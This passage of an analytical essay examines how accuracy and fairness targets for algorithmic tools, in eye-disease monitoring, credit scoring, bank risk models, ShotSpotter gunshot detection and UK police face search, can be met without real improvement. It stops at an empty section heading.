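The weakness of the measure shows up in an invented example of 1,000 visits, with the disease stable at half of them.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes called stable | 450 | 300 |
| Of these, really active (under-treated) | 40 | 10 |
| Negative predictive value | 91% | 97% |
| Stable eyes called active (over-treated) | 90 | 210 |

Tool B scores higher because it spares 30 eyes from under-treatment, but it over-treats 120 more, or four for each eye it spares. Many patients would accept that trade-off, but the measure sets no limit on over-treatment. A tool that classified only 10 eyes as stable, all of them correctly, would score 100% and over-treat the other 490 stable eyes. Its developer could reach that score by moving the cutoff, without improving the software.

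Hogg and colleagues considered over-treatment in their secondary outcomes, which include other measures of accuracy with full counts of both kinds of error, the treatment intervals that would result from the software's outputs, and a review of individual mistakes. But they calculated the sample size for the primary outcome alone and set no pass mark for the secondary outcomes.

Two years later, Hogg, Talks and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Dual site external validation of artificial intelligence-enabled treatment monitoring*. They tested 13 rules on 521 pairs of visits at eye clinics in Newcastle and London, and every rule passed. The simplest rule called the disease active if there was any increase in fluid or in one other kind of abnormal material. The rule they preferred called it active only if fluid increased by more than 0.001 cubic millimetres within the retina or 0.002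 beneath it. The table compares these two rules with the clinicians' decisions. The error counts for the clinicians and the simplest rule are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Clinicians | Any increase | Preferred rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active eyes called stable | 69 | about 10 | 15 |
| Stable eyes called active | 86 | about 190 | 84 |
| Negative predictive value | 81.6% | about 95% | 95.3% |
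| Positive predictive value | 41.5% | about 39% | 57.8% |
| Relative negative predictive value | | 1.17 | 1.17 |

The two rules have the same score on the primary outcome, though one over-treats more than twice as many eyes as the other. A developer who cared only about passing could have stopped at the first rule. Hogg and colleagues kept going to raise the positive predictive value without lowering the negative one. They chose the second rule using the Newcastle scans and then tested it on the London scans, where it also did well. There it misclassified 10 active eyes as stable, compared with 36 for the clinicians.

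The claim that the software could reduce over-treatment is harder to support. It is based on the positive predictive value, which rose from 41.5% for the clinicians to 57.8% for the software. This rose mainly because the software correctly identified 54 more active eyes, while the number of stable eyes wrongly called active hardly changed, from 86 to 84. The software called the disease active at 199 visits and the clinicians at 147, so on these visits it would have brought more patients back early. The large benefit is in under-treatment, where errors fell from 69 to 15.

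The primary outcome also gives little protection against the harm that patients feared most. The disease was stable at 75% of the visits, so a tool that called every eye stable would have a negative predictive value of 75%. Dividing that by the clinicians' 81.6% gives 0.92, which is above the margin of 0.90, even though the tool would have missed all 130 eyes with active disease. By a rough calculation, the tool would have narrowly failed in a study of this size because the confidence interval would have extended below 0.90, but it would very probably have passed in a study ten times as large. Requiring a minimum sensitivity would rule out such a tool.

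The harm from a wrong "stable" verdict depends on what happens next. In their protocol, Hogg and colleagues say the worst result would be a delay of two or four weeks before the next injection, and they cite an estimate that, over a year, 22% of patients already wait more than four weeks too long. Some of the clinicians' apparent errors may have been sensible decisions, such as fitting an appointment around a patient's other commitments.

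By contrast, *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD* compares a product already certified in Europe with clinicians' decisions to treat. The researchers sent only the disagreements to senior readers for a final ruling. This is discrepant resolution again, which can raise the software's figures but not lower them. However, the researchers locked the software version before the analysis and kept results that exclude uncertain cases separate from the main outcome.

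In both studies, the software's assessments came too late to affect the visits analysed, so the studies show only that a target based on negative predictive value could lead to more injections. When Hogg and colleagues wrote up their results, the approved products for reading these scans still required a clinician to make the decision. A clinician might override the software's false alarms or follow them to be safe. To find out, researchers would have to give the software's assessments to some clinics and not others, then count the injections and measure patients' sight.

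## How can a credit model pass its tests without lending more fairly or safely?

Lenders use credit models to estimate how likely an applicant is to default (fail to repay). Regulators may want the lender to approve similar shares of different groups, or to hold enough money to survive if many borrowers default. The medical targets described so far compare a tool's answers with the patient's true condition. A fairness target compares two groups of applicants, so a lender can meet it by treating one group worse. A bank's safety target often depends on the bank's own forecast of its losses, so the bank can meet it by forecasting smaller losses.

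### The adverse impact ratio

The usual measure of fairness in loan approvals is the adverse impact ratio. It is the approval rate of a protected group, such as Black applicants or women, divided by that of a comparison group. Suppose 800 people from each group apply, and the lender approves 60% of the comparison group and 45% of the protected group. The ratio is 0.75. Under a convention called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. The table shows three ways to reach 0.80.

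| What the lender does | Comparison group approved | Protected group approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 480 of 800 (60%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Approves 24 more people in the protected group | 480 of 800 (60%) | 384 of 800 (48%) | 0.80 |
| Refuses 30 more people in the comparison group | 450 of 800 (56.25%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 0.80 |
| Deters 50 people in the protected group whom it would have refused | 480 of 800 (60%) | 360 of 750 (48%) | 0.80 |

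Only the first of these changes gives anyone in the protected group a loan. American law forbids lenders to use race in the decision, so a lender could not simply refuse 30 white applicants. But it could choose a model that happens to approve fewer applicants from the comparison group. If those 30 applicants had only just qualified, the lender might lose little profit.

Deterring weak applicants is even easier, and it can happen unintentionally when a lender advertises mainly to people likely to qualify. Relman Colfax, a law firm that spent three years reviewing the online lender Upstart, warns about this in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). If a lender's marketing has already screened out disadvantaged applicants, equal approval rates among those who remain are weak evidence that it lends fairly.

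American employment regulators set out the four-fifths rule in hiring guidelines in 1978, and courts have treated it as a rule of thumb, according to *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024). Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still be discriminatory if it is statistically significant. In 2023 the federal housing department declined to set a threshold in its discrimination rule. Relman Colfax used a stricter threshold of 0.90 for Upstart. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) criticise programmers for building the rule into popular fairness software without the legal detail around it.

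A fixed ratio is also a poor test when few people apply. If a lender approves 12 of 20 people in one group and 9 of 20 in the other, the ratio is 0.75, but one more approval in the second group would raise it to 0.83. Relman Colfax therefore investigated a gap only if it was also too large to explain by chance.

### Loans on worse terms

The ratio counts a loan at 30% interest the same as one at 10%. As *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) points out, lenders can also discriminate by charging higher rates, setting lower credit limits or demanding more guarantees. The lender in the example could approve the extra 24 people at rates that many of them would struggle to pay, and its ratio would still rise to 0.80.

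Relman Colfax checked Upstart's interest rates separately, using the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average rates divided by the standard deviation of all the rates. The firm pursued a gap only if the result was above 0.30. If rates had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, a group could pay an average of 1.7 points more, or about $170 a year on a $10,000 debt, without triggering a review. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher rates at Upstart, but none of the gaps reached the threshold.

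### D-hacking

A lender does not break American law just by having a low ratio. Under the disparate impact doctrine, a policy that treats everyone alike on paper can be illegal if it harms a protected group more than others. The lender can defend the policy by showing it serves a legitimate business need. Even then, the lender is liable if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need.

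Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) explain in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a prediction problem almost always has several models that perform equally well overall but affect groups differently. They argue that lenders should have a duty to search for the less discriminatory ones. But a lender that tries many models can end up with one that looks fair only on its test data. Black, Gillis and Hall call this discrimination hacking, or d-hacking, after "p-hacking", in which researchers rerun an analysis until the result looks statistically significant.

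They demonstrated the risk with four standard types of model, each trained to approve men and women at similar rates. They randomly split records of 2,754 Boston mortgage applications into training and test data ten times. The table gives the gap in approval rates between men and women.

| Model | Average gap over ten splits | Gap in the split that most favoured logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
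| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

Logistic regression had by far the largest gap on average, but a lender that reported only the split in the last column could present it as the fairest of the four. German credit records showed the same pattern, with logistic regression's gap averaging 9.2 points but falling to 0.8 in one split. Those test sets held only 200 people. If 100 were men and 100 were women, and 70% were approved, chance alone would typically shift the gap by 6 or 7 points.

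The experiment doesn't show that the 6.7-point result was pure luck. Each split produced a newly trained model as well as a new test set, so the model with that result may really have been fairer than the other nine. To find out, a lender would have to test it on new applicants.

A second experiment did use fresh data. Black, Gillis and Hall trained and tested models on applications from the county that includes Boston, then applied them to a more rural area nearby. The gap for logistic regression grew from 8.7 points to 30.6. They repeated the test with models that predicted income, moving from California to Tennessee. All eight models had wider gaps in the new place, and in both cases the model that had looked fairest was no longer the fairest. A lender could therefore, deliberately or by accident, test its model in a region where it looks fairer than it would elsewhere.

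These demonstrations are small and use default software settings. They show that one fairness figure from one test set is weak evidence, but not that any lender has d-hacked. Black, Gillis and Hall recommend that lenders publish confidence intervals for fairness as they would for accuracy, register their test method in advance and record every analysis they run. They also support an earlier proposal for regulators to test models on a hidden set of hypothetical applicants. Developers can eventually tune models even to hidden data, so the regulator would have to replace the set regularly.

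Their legal argument is that courts have long made people who allege discrimination prove that a gap is not due to chance, so a company that claims its model is fair should have to meet the same standard. This seems reasonable, especially since the company usually holds the data.

### How much accuracy should a fairer model be allowed to lose?

Upstart's model helps partner banks decide whom to lend to and at what rate, partly based on where applicants went to college. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that this penalised people who had attended Black and Hispanic-serving colleges, but Upstart disputed the claim. Upstart, the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, then appointed Relman Colfax to test the model.

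Relman Colfax found no evidence that any single variable acted as a proxy for race, but the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. The firm said such gaps were not unusual in credit models. Upstart called them "an industry-wide challenge", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

The third of the firm's four reports, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), described an alternative model that would have narrowed the gap. Upstart had updated its own model before the firm finished the analysis, so the firm instead recommended a method for choosing future models. Upstart accepted most of the recommendations, but the two sides never agreed on how much accuracy a fairer model could be allowed to lose.

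In an invented example, Upstart's current model has errors of 480, 500 and 520 on three samples of borrowers, and a fairer model has errors of 485, 505 and 525 on the same samples. Upstart would compare the models sample by sample, find the fairer one 5 points worse each time, and reject it. Relman Colfax would estimate how much the current model's average error could vary by chance, about 12 points here, and accept any alternative within that margin, including this one. On Upstart's real data, the margin was 10 points on a confidential error scale.

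Upstart's method is better at detecting a real difference, because any quirk of a sample affects both models. Relman Colfax replied that a real difference can still be too small to matter in business. The firm trained simplified versions of both models on older loans and compared them on loans from early 2019. The fairer model was 8.9 points worse on the older loans but only 0.4 points worse on the later ones, and it did better on two of five subsets. The firm acknowledged that it had used some later data to choose the fairer model's variables, so this evidence is only suggestive.

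Relman Colfax's margin shrinks as the lender tests on more samples. It was 10 points with five samples, and would have been about 5 points with the 15 that Upstart normally used. A loss of 8 points could therefore pass or fail depending on how many samples the lender chose, even though it would harm the business equally. Relman Colfax said the narrower margin would not have changed its choice of alternative model. Some lenders instead fix a tolerance in advance, such as a 5% loss of performance, because they would not rebuild a model over a loss that small. A fixed tolerance is harder to manipulate, but small losses can still add up over many updates (bio-creep).

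Upstart's stricter rule, which accepts no loss of accuracy, creates a different risk. Developers tune the current model to score as well as possible on the chosen measure of accuracy, so a fairer alternative will usually score slightly worse. A lender that follows the rule can run an elaborate search for alternatives, document it fully and almost never change its model. Relman Colfax warned that such a search could become "window-dressing". Upstart said its own approach could substantially reduce disparities, but Relman Colfax did not verify this.

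The four-fifths rule also affected how hard Upstart would search for alternatives. Upstart agreed to search whenever the ratio fell below 0.90, but it planned to use its newest, stronger method mainly when the ratio was below 0.80, citing operating costs. This gives developers a reason to stop just above 0.80, since a model at 0.81 usually would not get the stronger search. Relman Colfax recommended using the stronger method for any ratio below 0.90.

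Neither side's accuracy tests could show whether Upstart had been refusing people who would have repaid, because the data covered only loans that Upstart had approved and borrowers had accepted. If earlier models had led Upstart to reject such people, there would be no repayment records to correct the mistake.

Fair-lending tests are common in the industry but not uniform. In the interview study *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), every participant from an institution covered by fair-lending law described a dedicated team, but testing practices varied widely.

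### The 2026 change to federal credit rules

The legal pressure behind these searches weakened in 2026. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had long allowed a lending policy to be judged discriminatory by its effects alone. In April the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees the regulation, removed that principle. According to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the CFPB now treats a neutral criterion as discriminatory only if a lender intentionally uses it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic.

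The CFPB argued that the Act does not mention effects, and that liability for effects might push lenders to balance approvals by race, which could be unconstitutional. The second argument is somewhat persuasive against using a numerical ratio, since a lender worried about its ratio has a reason to manage approvals by group. It is less persuasive against searching for equally accurate models that exclude fewer people.

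The rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and matters most for credit cards, car loans and unsecured personal loans. Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, a commentary that favours the change, notes that home loans remain subject to disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and that the rule does not affect state laws. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

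The courts may still reverse the change. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued over the new rule in federal court on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). In a separate case, a federal appeals court had recently let a disparate-impact suit against a credit union proceed (National Law Review, *CFPB Issues New Fair Lending Rule on Disparate Impact Discrimination*). For now, a lender that makes only unsecured loans has less federal reason to calculate the ratio, and so less reason to game it.

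### Banks that estimate their own risk

For bank safety, the main target is a minimum amount of capital, money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. International standards, known as the Basel rules, generally require capital of at least 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. Each loan counts for more or less than its face value depending on how risky it is:

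required capital = 8% × risk weight × size of the loan

Plosser and Santos, in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, explain that the first version of the rules gave each broad category of loan a fixed risk weight. The second version, Basel II, let banks use their own models. A loan's weight then depended on the bank's estimates of how likely the borrower was to default, how much the bank would lose in a default and how much the borrower would owe at that point.

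Suppose a bank has lent €100 million to companies that each have a 2% chance of defaulting within a year. Under the Basel II formula, with typical assumptions about losses and the length of the loans, the risk weight is about 115% and the bank needs €9.2 million of capital. If the bank reports a default probability of 1% instead, the risk weight falls to about 92% and the bank needs only €7.4 million. A bank with €7.4 million of capital could therefore meet the requirement by underreporting the default probability, without raising money or making any of its loans safer.

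*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses data on individual loans from Germany, where banks could choose the model-based approach from 2007. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, according to a Cato Institute summary. A bank waiting for approval could therefore have some loans under its own models and others still under the standard rules. Reported default probabilities and risk weights were significantly lower for the loans already under the banks' own models.

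Borrowers did not become correspondingly safer. An earlier version of the paper found that banks' estimated default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual rates. Loans made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates than other loans, but lower risk weights. They also carried higher interest rates, which suggests that the banks knew these loans were riskier and charged for the risk.

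Part of the error could have been unintentional, because the financial crisis began soon after the new rules, and a model built on data from good years would have underestimated defaults in bad ones. Comparing loans inside and outside the new system over the same period reduces this problem, though the loans that banks moved first may have differed from the rest. But Behn and colleagues also found that banks with more to gain from low estimates understated risk by more, which bad luck does not easily explain.

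Plosser and Santos found similar evidence in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018) by comparing different banks' risk estimates for the same borrowers, using large loans the banks had made jointly. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, even after accounting for some banks being more optimistic in general. The pattern was stronger for large, risky loans and for borrowers who were hard to assess. An earlier version of the paper found differences of up to 1 percentage point in estimated default probability across a whole portfolio.

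Differences between banks' estimates can't show which bank was right. But the low-capital banks' estimates also explained the loans' interest rates less well, so they probably contained less information about risk. The German study helps show which estimates were accurate by comparing them with actual defaults.

The banks in these studies used statistical models, many of them simple, rather than the kind of machine learning Upstart uses, so the results are evidence about incentives, not about any particular technology. Supervisors inspected and approved the German models before banks could use them, but the estimates were still too low. A more complex model would probably be harder to inspect.

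### A floor under the banks' estimates

In 2017 the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes the rules, responded with an "output floor". A bank can still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the total under the standard rules. Countries have been phasing in the floor.

If the standard rules give a bank €100 million of risk-weighted assets and its own models give €60 million, the floor raises the models' figure to €72.5 million and the required capital from €4.8 million to €5.8 million. The bank gains nothing by lowering its estimates further. The floor limits how much capital a wrong estimate can save the bank, but it doesn't correct the estimate. A bank whose honest figure is €90 million can still save capital by reporting €75 million.

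The main objection to the floor is that it makes capital requirements less sensitive to risk, when regulators allowed models in order to make them more sensitive. Suppose an accurate model gives €50 million of risk-weighted assets for one bank's loans and €70 million for another's, while the standard rules give €100 million for both. The floor raises both banks to €72.5 million. The safer bank could then switch to loans as risky as the other bank's and earn more interest without needing extra capital.

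This objection is strongest for ordinary mortgages and other loans with long records of defaults, where supervisors can check whether a low estimate is justified. It is weaker for large loans to companies that rarely default, because a supervisor may wait many years before learning from losses that an estimate was too low.

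## How have policing tools met their accuracy figures while false alarms continued?

Police forces also judge software by accuracy figures, but they can rarely check its results as well as a hospital or a bank can. A biopsy shows whether a mole was cancerous, and a borrower eventually repays or defaults. Officers who reach an empty street after a gunshot alert often can't tell whether someone fired a gun or set off a firework. The accuracy figure then depends on how people count unconfirmed cases and whether they include false alarms at all.

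### New York's gunshot contract

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that detects and locates gunfire. New York City has more than 2,000 of its sensors. Software filters the sounds they pick up. An employee of the supplier, SoundThinking, then reviews each recording and decides, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police.

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) added a performance target when it renewed the contract in 2021. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in 2024, the system has to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covers and locate it to within 25 metres. If it falls short in a borough in at least two months of a quarter, the city gets back two weeks of fees for that borough. The score is:

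published alerts ÷ (published alerts + missed incidents + false negatives)

Published alerts are all the alerts the company sends to the police. A missed incident is a confirmed shooting that the sensors did not detect. A false negative is a shooting that the sensors detected but the software or the reviewer dismissed as some other noise.

The formula counts every alert as a success, so a false alert raises the score. Sensitivity, which the formula resembles, counts only true cases as successes.

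In Manhattan in January 2022, the company sent 102 alerts and failed to report 20 shootings, which gave a score of 102 out of 122, or 84%. Another 78 alerts would have raised the score to 180 out of 200, or 90%, even if fireworks had caused all of them. With a pass mark of 90%, nine alerts of any kind offset one missed shooting. The target took effect only in March 2022, but the same arithmetic applied afterwards. In June, Manhattan scored 86% and would have passed with 56 more alerts.

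The contract also counts a miss only if the police confirm that there was a shooting, but it counts an alert whether or not they confirm it. If officers had confirmed one in five of the January alerts, the highest rate the auditors found in any month they sampled, the system would have caught about 20 of 40 confirmed shootings, or 50%.

The accuracy formula leaves out misses that the police never learn about, and they usually learn of one only through a 911 call or a patrol. SoundThinking's main argument for buying the system is that many shootings go unreported, which is also a reason to doubt the system's score. In its reply to the audit, SoundThinking (2024) cites a police report that 75% to 80% of shootings in New York are not reported to 911. If the same is true of the shootings the system misses, the 20 known misses in January would imply 80 to 100 in total, and the system would have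 detected only 50% to 56% of the gunfire even if all 102 alerts were real. This estimate is rough, because louder or more serious shootings may be easier for both sensors and neighbours to notice.

### What officers found on arrival

Outside Manhattan, the system met its target throughout 2022, and in the first half of 2023 it scored above 90% in all five boroughs. During those six months, officers confirmed a shooting after only 8% to 13% of alerts. In the two months of 2022 that the auditors sampled, the figures were 20% and 17%. The Record's *Police records show ShotSpotter is wildly inaccurate in New York City* reports that public defenders in Brooklyn obtained police data on about 62,000 alerts over nine years, and that officers had confirmed 16% of them.

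The auditors examined June 2023 most closely.

| Officers' finding | Alerts | Share | Time spent on the preliminary investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% | not included in the estimate |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% | 411.2 hours |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% | 15.7 hours |

The unconfirmed and unfounded alerts took 426.9 hours. That is almost 36 twelve-hour shifts if one officer answered each alert, and twice that if two did. The estimate is imprecise because officers sometimes leave before or after the recorded closing time.

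The NYPD replied that an unconfirmed alert is not necessarily false, because the shooter may have left no shell casings and witnesses may have stayed silent. Evidence may also turn up later, but the department does not update its records when it does. The department said it was open to a better standard but that the auditors had not recommended one.

Unconfirmed alerts may or may not have been gunfire, so the share of ShotSpotter alerts in June 2023 that were real could be anywhere from 13%, if every unconfirmed alert was false, to 95%, if every one was real. New York City Comptroller Brad Lander overlooked this range in a press release, *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), when he said that false positives sent officers to car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87% of the time. Most of the alerts in that 87% could not be classified as real or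 false.

In its *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), a rebuttal to a campaign group that opposes its system, SoundThinking argues that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire because it comes with a recording. But the dispute is about whether the company's reviewers interpret such recordings correctly, so a reviewer's decision to issue an alert can't prove that the sound was gunfire.

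Results from other cities leave the range wide. Denver's police found shell casings after 6,672 of 25,217 alerts (26%) between 2020 and June 2026, according to CBS News' *Denver's ShotSpotter gunshot detection system contract set to expire* (2026). Chicago officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of more than 50,000 alerts (about 9%), by SoundThinking's own account. Each city defines confirmation differently, and some forces may search harder than others. The threefold difference between cities using the same product suggests that the confirmation rate partly measures police work.

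The system also found shootings that the police might not have heard about. Nobody had called 911 for 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023. For each of those 33, the city spent about 13 hours on unconfirmed and unfounded alerts, which many people would accept if it meant finding a wounded person sooner. The system may have found more than 33 unreported shootings, because a 911 call is one way to confirm an alert, so shootings that nobody reported are less likely to be confirmed.

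Officers also reached the scene of an alert an average of 1 minute 38 seconds faster than they reached outdoor shots reported to 911. The police say the real advantage is greater because callers hesitate before they dial. The audit measured the hours spent on false alarms but not the resulting stops or searches of residents. Critics worry most about officers arriving in minority neighbourhoods expecting a gunman when there is none.

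### An incentive to send more alerts

Lander's office says the contract gives the company a significant incentive to over-report. The formula supports that claim, but the audit doesn't show that anyone deliberately padded the number of alerts, and some of its figures suggest otherwise. The system fell short of the 90% target in Manhattan in 30 of the 41 months to December 2022. The company gave up fees for two quarters of 2022, when a few dozen extra alerts a month could have avoided that loss.

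Manhattan's score rose from 81% in January and February 2022 to 91% in November and December. The first two months had 207 alerts and 50 missed shootings (including false negatives), while the last two had 258 alerts and 27 missed shootings. With 27 misses but still only 207 alerts, the score would have been 88%, so fewer recorded misses account for about 8 of the 10 points. The company told the auditors that it had moved and replaced sensors in Harlem, where noise and dense buildings made gunfire harder to detect, and this may have helped.

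The extra 51 alerts account for the other 2 points, and without them the score would have stayed below 90%. They may have been for real gunfire. But a reviewer who can't decide about a recording has a reason to send the alert, since a missed shooting lowers the score and a false alert doesn't. Ordinary caution would have the same effect, because most people would rather send a patrol unnecessarily than leave a shooting victim without help. The number of alerts alone isn't enough to tell which motive applied.

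In February 2025 Lander declined to register the contract renewal, for procedural reasons unrelated to the audit. Two weeks later SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. The system was still in use in February 2026, when a police policy described how officers receive its alerts (NYPD, 2026). Denver plans to stop using it by the end of 2026.

### Where the 97% accuracy figure comes from

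SoundThinking advertises an accuracy of 97% across all its customers and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It paid a consultancy to check these claims, and the results appear in Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022). The consultants did not listen to recordings or test the sensors. They recalculated the figures from the company's own database, which works as follows:

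1. The company sends an alert, which counts as correct unless a customer complains.
2. A police force that suspects a mistake reports it to the company.
3. The company reviews the report and decides whether there was an error.
4. If it agrees, it records a false positive, a false negative, a missed shooting or a wrong location.

ShotSpotter sent 672,496 alerts from 2019 to 2021. Consultants at Edgeworth Economics put accuracy at 97.69% and found that customers had reported 0.36% of gunfire alerts as false. Edgeworth's *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) reported almost the same figures for the following year.

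An alert that officers can't confirm counts as a success. In New York in June 2023, officers classified 5% of alerts as unfounded, about 14 times the national rate of reported false positives. June may be a bad month for fireworks, and New York may differ from other cities, but a gap that large could also mean police forces report few of the false alarms they identify.

To check for underreporting, the consultants removed the customers that reported the fewest errors, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They got much the same result when they assumed that those customers should have reported errors as often as a customer at the 10th percentile. These checks show that a few unusually quiet customers did not distort the average, but they don't test what would happen if nearly all customers reported too little. If police forces reported only one false alert in ten, the true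 rate would be 3.6%, and if they reported one in a hundred, it would be 36%.

Police forces have a much stronger reason to report some errors than others. If the system misses a shooting and officers find a victim, somebody is likely to ask why there was no alert. After a false alarm, the officers simply leave. SoundThinking argues that its customers do have a reason to report false alarms, because its contracts guarantee 90% accuracy and fees go down if the system falls short. It describes a formula that subtracts both false positives and false negatives:

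accuracy = 1 − (false positives + false negatives) ÷ (all alerts + false negatives)

This formula is better than the one in the New York audit, in which reported false positives don't affect the score. But it still treats an alert as correct until someone reports it as false. For the New York alerts of June 2023, leaving out missed shootings, it would give a score of 95% if only unfounded alerts count as false, and 13% if unconfirmed alerts do too. A customer could therefore conclude that the system passed easily or failed badly, depending on how the customer counted 771 unresolved alerts.

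A law review article, *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), argues that the company skipped the validation tests expected of a forensic method and that its accuracy claims have no legitimate scientific basis. SoundThinking answers this criticism with the consultants' report. The consultants confirmed the company's arithmetic, but a validation test would have to use sounds whose source the testers already knew.

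### Face searches in the Police National Database

British police use face-recognition software to identify suspects from CCTV, phone footage and other images. The software compares a picture of an unknown person with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database and gives each comparison a similarity score. If no photograph scores above a cutoff, the search returns nothing. Otherwise it returns a list of possible matches, which trained staff then examine.

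The government published an independent test of the software in December 2025. The headline result in the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) is that the software, at the setting police use, returns the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. The summary adds that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software is more likely to incorrectly include people from some groups, but it gives no figures for this.

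The figures are in the full report, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). Researchers at the laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images. The database also contained another picture of the volunteer in some searches but not in others, where any match was false. The table shows how the results changed with the cutoff. Its last five columns give the share of searches for people outside the database that returned at least one wrong person.

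| Cutoff | Right person returned | False match: everyone | Asian | Black | White | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

The Home Office has refused to say which cutoff police now use. If its claim of "over 99%" comes from this test, the cutoff is probably about 0.80 or lower. At 0.80, nearly one in ten searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a false match, compared with about one in a thousand for white women. Lowering the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.70 improves the headline figure by less than one percentage point but multiplies false matches by twelve.

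A fairness target based on a ratio would make the lowest cutoff look best. At 0.80, the false-match rate for Black people is more than 100 times the rate for white people, although the white rate is so close to zero that the exact ratio means little. The ratio falls to about 10 at 0.75 and about 4 at 0.70. It falls because the rate for white people rises proportionally faster, even as the rate for Black people rises from 5.5% to 51%.

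Raising the cutoff makes the software miss more correct matches, and these misses are also uneven across racial groups. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software returned the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. Victims of crime could lose out if police fail to identify a suspect because of a missed match.

A false match mainly affects the person whose custody photograph the software returns, who may be wrongly suspected of a crime. This person is usually from the same group as the person in the search image. The laboratory's researchers estimated who would appear at the top of the false matches if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. With a cutoff of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of these people, though they account for about 1% of arrests in the groups studied. White men would be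 the largest group, at 29%, but they account for 69% of arrests. The researchers add that whom police search for can affect this balance more than bias in the software does.

### A higher cutoff, reversed within weeks

Police leaders had known about the bias for more than a year before the government published these results. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of it in September 2024 from an earlier review by the same laboratory. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher cutoff, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained about getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed the change the following month.

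At the current rate of about 25,000 searches a month, that fall would mean roughly 10,500 fewer with a possible match each month. The police documents that Wilding and Boffey quote describe "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", but the reported figures don't separate correct leads from false ones. The number of searches with a possible match is a poor measure of effectiveness because, like the number of published alerts in New York, it increases when the software makes more false matches.

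Still, the police may have lost many good leads. In the laboratory test, raising the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.85 reduced the rate of correct matches by only 1.6 percentage points, but the volunteers' photographs were mostly clear and well lit. CCTV images are often much worse, so a correct match may get a lower score. Many suspects may also not have been in the database, in which case most of the lost leads were false. To judge the reversal fairly, the police would need to check a sample of the searches whose results disappeared.

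The laboratory test also does not show how often false matches happen in practice. The real database is about 100 times as large as the test database, so each search has more chances to find a lookalike. The mix of people in it is different too, and poor images may change the scores of wrong matches as well as right ones.

The Home Office's main reply is that people make every decision. A trained user and an investigating officer must both examine a possible match, and police must look for other evidence before acting on it. Human review surely stops some mistakes, and the laboratory did not test it. But the staff see the faces that the software rated most similar to the suspect, which are likely to be the hardest to tell apart. The Home Office does not say how many false matches the staff catch.

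As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design". POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, links retrospective face-search technology to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. False matches can also lead police to question people without arresting them, and nobody knows how many people this has affected.

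Outside regulators had little chance to challenge the reversal. The deputy head of the ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told her office about the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Home Office has since asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter, and in December 2025 it expected the inspection to begin by the end of March 2026.

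### The replacement software

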